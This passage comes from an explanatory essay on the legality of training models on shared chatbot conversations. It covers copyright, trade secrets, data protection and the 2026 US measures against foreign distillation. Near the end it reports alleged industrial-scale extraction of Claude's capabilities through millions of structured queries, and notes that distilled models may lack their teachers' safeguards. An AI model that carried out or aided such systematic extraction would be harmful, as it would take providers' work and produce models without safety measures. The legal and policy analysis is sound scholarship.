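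Even where copyright exists, the provider may have given it away. OpenAI transfers to the user whatever rights it has in a reply, and Google promises not to claim ownership of original content that users generate. Anthropic also transfers its rights, but only if the customer complies with its terms. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that users can therefore publish replies under a permissive licence, and that OpenAI's restrictions don't bind people who later obtain the data. He is probably right about people who never agreed to OpenAI's terms, such as the researcher. But the user is still bound by their own promise to OpenAI, since people can own something and also agree not to use it in a particular way.

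In Britain, by contrast, a written work that a computer generates without a human author can still have copyright, which lasts 50 years. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. For the tenant's letter, that could be the tenant, who asked for it, or OpenAI, which built and ran the system. British courts have hardly tested the rule, and a government consultation that opened in December 2024 asked whether to keep it.

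The British rule may help users more than providers. The tenant would own the copyright either as the author or, if OpenAI counts as the author, because OpenAI's terms transfer it to him. The researcher would then need his permission or a legal exception. One exception lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a contract can't override it. This exception probably covers her training run, but it would not let her publish the 6,000 conversations as a dataset or use them to build a commercial product.

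### Trade secrets and computer access

Trade secret law can also apply to strangers who obtained the secret by improper means. A large collection of answers might be a trade secret even if each answer is publicly available. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants hired a hacker who copied 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and they then ran a competing service. In 2020, a federal appeals court accepted that the database as a whole could be a trade secret, and reasoned that the public had permission to collect only as many quotes as a human could. The court affirmed in 2024 that the copying was improper.

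Tiwari thinks this reasoning might help AI providers but doubts that it extends far enough. Compulife's website gave visitors only implicit permission, whereas an AI provider expressly sells customers the right to ask questions. The defendants also had to copy the order of Compulife's copyrighted code to collect the quotes. A court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a customer who stays within the limits of a paid account.

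The researcher is even further removed from the conduct in *Compulife*, because she has asked the assistants nothing and her 6,000 conversations are about one seven-thousandth of the number of quotes in that case. The provider's most obvious secrets are the model's weights and the human comparisons used to tune it, and a saved conversation contains neither. Even if she could work out those secrets from the replies, American federal law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a trade secret. The providers' contracts forbid reverse engineering, but she hasn't signed one.

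The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, fits even less well. It punishes people who enter a computer system without authorisation, and Tiwari argues that a customer with a valid account hasn't done so. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is entitled to see certain information doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The researcher has only visited the site that hosts the conversations, where anyone can download them, and hasn't entered the providers' systems.

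### What the users agreed to

Users wrote half of every conversation, and what they agreed to depends on the collection.

By creating public links to their ChatGPT conversations, ShareGPT users evidently accepted that other people might read them, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let anyone train a model on them. Others then copied the conversations into datasets. An uploader who attaches a licence to such a dataset can't grant rights that belong to the users.

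WildChat has a clearer basis because its users had to agree to the collection and release of their chats before they could use the free chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI now distributes the data under an open licence that requires attribution. That licence covers rights in the collection as a database, so it doesn't settle who owns text a user pasted into a message.

LMSYS also told visitors that it might release their conversations. Anyone who downloads LMSYS-Chat-1M must accept a licence that forbids trying to identify users and lets LMSYS demand that copies be deleted. The licence also requires them to follow the terms of any model whose replies they use. A provider's ban on competing models could therefore bind the researcher through her agreement with LMSYS. But the provider isn't a party to that licence, so it would probably have to persuade LMSYS to enforce it.

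Users may also own the copyright in what they typed. A comment like "Too long" is too brief to be protected, but an unpublished story that a user pastes in for feedback is. The researcher copies these messages even if the student model never learns to reproduce them. In the United States, the researcher would rely on fair use, which permits some copying without permission. Tiwari explains that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) a federal court held that training a model on legitimately obtained books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. This ruling, which is only one district court's view, helps the researcher more with text that users posted themselves than with a pirated novel that someone pasted into a chat.

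### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart cover information about any identifiable person, whatever the dataset's licence allows. Removing the tenant's username may not take his conversation outside these laws, because his question could contain his address and the name of his landlord, who never agreed to any of this.

If the researcher works in Europe, she becomes responsible for this information as soon as she stores it, and she needs a legal basis for using it. Consent is one possible basis, but the tenant's consent could not cover his landlord. A university may be able to rely on its public task of doing research. Others often rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the work has a proper purpose and needs the data, and that people's own interests don't outweigh it. That test includes what people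 could reasonably expect. WildChat's users knew that researchers would study their conversations, while many of ShareGPT's users probably expected only friends and curious strangers to read theirs.

Stricter rules apply to information about health, sexuality, religion or political opinions. To use it, the researcher needs a further justification, such as explicit consent, scientific research under suitable safeguards, or the fact that the person clearly made the information public. A user who posts a conversation about his own diagnosis may have made it public in this sense, but if he posts one about his sister's diagnosis, she has not made that information public herself.

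The researcher must also tell people that she holds information about them. The GDPR makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, particularly in research, but she must still protect them in other ways, for example by publishing a notice. She should remove names and addresses unless the training needs them. It usually doesn't, because a student model can learn how to answer a tenant without his address.

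People may also ask her to delete their information or stop using it, although the law limits these rights for some research. Deleting a conversation from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so she would have to retrain the model without it. At Vicuna's cost per conversation, retraining on the other 5,999 would cost about $25. A developer with several million examples can't easily retrain after each request.

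The trained model may itself contain personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant. The researcher should therefore test whether her student model can repeat names or addresses before she publishes it.

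The United States has no general federal privacy law of this kind. State laws mostly apply to businesses above a certain size, and several exclude information that people have made public. So American users whose conversations she downloaded would find it harder to object than European users, unless she had violated the dataset's licence.

### What the 2026 measures are aimed at

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's capabilities. According to Karim, Anthropic alleged that they used millions of carefully structured queries. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* acknowledges that in spring 2026 the public case still rested on disclosures by the companies that said they were targets. The case didn't show how much any Chinese developer depended on distillation.

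The American government has responded with several measures, all directed at foreign companies:

| Measure | Date and status | Target |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | Issued 23 April 2026 | Foreign entities, mainly in China |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Introduced 15 April; approved 43–0 by the House Foreign Affairs Committee | Foreign "entities of concern" |
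| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | Introduced August; sent to the Senate Banking Committee | Foreign adversaries |
| Joint advisory AA26-251A | Issued September by the NSA, CISA and the FBI | Six Chinese AI companies |

The memorandum describes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In it, the White House promises to share information with American companies, develop defences with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum creates no new offence. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, notes that the memorandum also recognises legitimate distillation, including its role in developing open models.

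H.R. 8283 would go further by requiring the government to identify, within 180 days, foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from closed American models and the intermediaries that helped them. The government would publish their names, and a committee would vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. The president could also freeze their property. IAPS wants Congress to treat such extraction as trade secret theft as well, which the version approved by a House committee did not do.

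Tiwari reported in November that both bills were still in committee. Just Security reported in the spring that Congress might add H.R. 8283 to the annual defence bill, so it could still pass without a separate vote. The September advisory treats industrial-scale distillation by the six companies as a national security threat, but it imposes no duties on researchers because it is only an advisory.

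An American or European researcher with 6,000 shared conversations almost certainly falls outside all four measures. She isn't a foreign entity of concern, hasn't queried a closed model, and has far fewer conversations than were collected in the campaigns the government describes. A researcher at a Chinese company or institution can be less sure, because the bills define their targets partly by an organisation's country of origin.

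Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that H.R. 8283's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of providers' terms of service, which companies write themselves and change often. A company could widen the reach of federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. She wants Congress to target account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to explicitly protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. The researcher here has broken no terms, but this protection would matter to a foreign academic who requested a few thousand replies directly.

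The bills could also affect open-model research indirectly. Many developers now build on Chinese open models or train on their replies, as Rufus-Air's developers did. Just Security warns that freezing a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products use its open models. Even a researcher who had never used Claude or ChatGPT might then have to check whether she could still use the base model she was training.

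Tiwari's main complaint is that neither bill covers an American company that trains on replies from another American company's model. She proposes a domestic law against systematic, large-scale extraction intended to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, testing and work on compatibility. The law would distinguish extraction from ordinary use by its volume, pattern and purpose. By those standards, a case against the researcher over the 6,000 conversations would be very weak.

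### Is it fair for providers to object?

Anthropic gives two reasons for its ban. It has invested heavily in making Claude helpful and safe, and doesn't want customers to use that investment to build direct competitors. It also warns that a model trained on Claude's replies may lack Claude's safety measures, and that Anthropic can't monitor how people use such a model.

The argument about investment is reasonable against a company that buys millions of replies to avoid paying for its own research, but it is much weaker against an academic researcher. A few thousand general conversations pass on mostly style, and the provider loses little if the researcher's model learns to format lists. OpenAI and Anthropic have also agreed that users own the replies they receive.

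The concern about safeguards has some support, since student models can refuse less often than their teachers. But the researcher may otherwise use an open base model with no safety tuning, and training it on conversations with a cautious assistant could make it safer. A ban on competing models also addresses this risk poorly, because it forbids even carefully trained competitors and doesn't cover unsafe tools that don't compete.

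Critics reply that the providers built their own models from other people's work without asking. The facts in *Bartz* support them. The court found that Anthropic had kept a permanent library of pirated books, and the company agreed in September 2025 to settle the case for $1.5 billion. Anthropic may also train on its consumers' conversations unless they opt out, but they may not use the same conversations to train a competitor.

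Karim compares distillation to a student taking notes at a professor's public lectures and turning them into a shorter course. The comparison applies equally to providers' own training on books and websites, so a provider that defends that training as learning can't easily call distillation theft.

The providers' best answer is that a student trained to imitate Claude may replace Claude, whereas a language model doesn't usually replace a particular novel. American courts consider such competition when they decide whether copying is fair. But authors make the same complaint about models that produce cheap books in large numbers, and in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a judge in the same federal district as *Bartz* thought that this kind of harm could often defeat a claim of fair use. If copying is unfair because it creates substitutes, the providers have to answer the authors' complaint too.

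Lemley and Henderson would rather have legislators than companies decide which uses of AI to forbid. They accept that providers would lose a tool against misuse if their terms proved unenforceable, but they think the terms also discourage honest research and competition. That discouragement may matter more than any lawsuit to a researcher with a small collection of conversations, because a university's lawyers can stop her project just because they are unsure how a court would rule.
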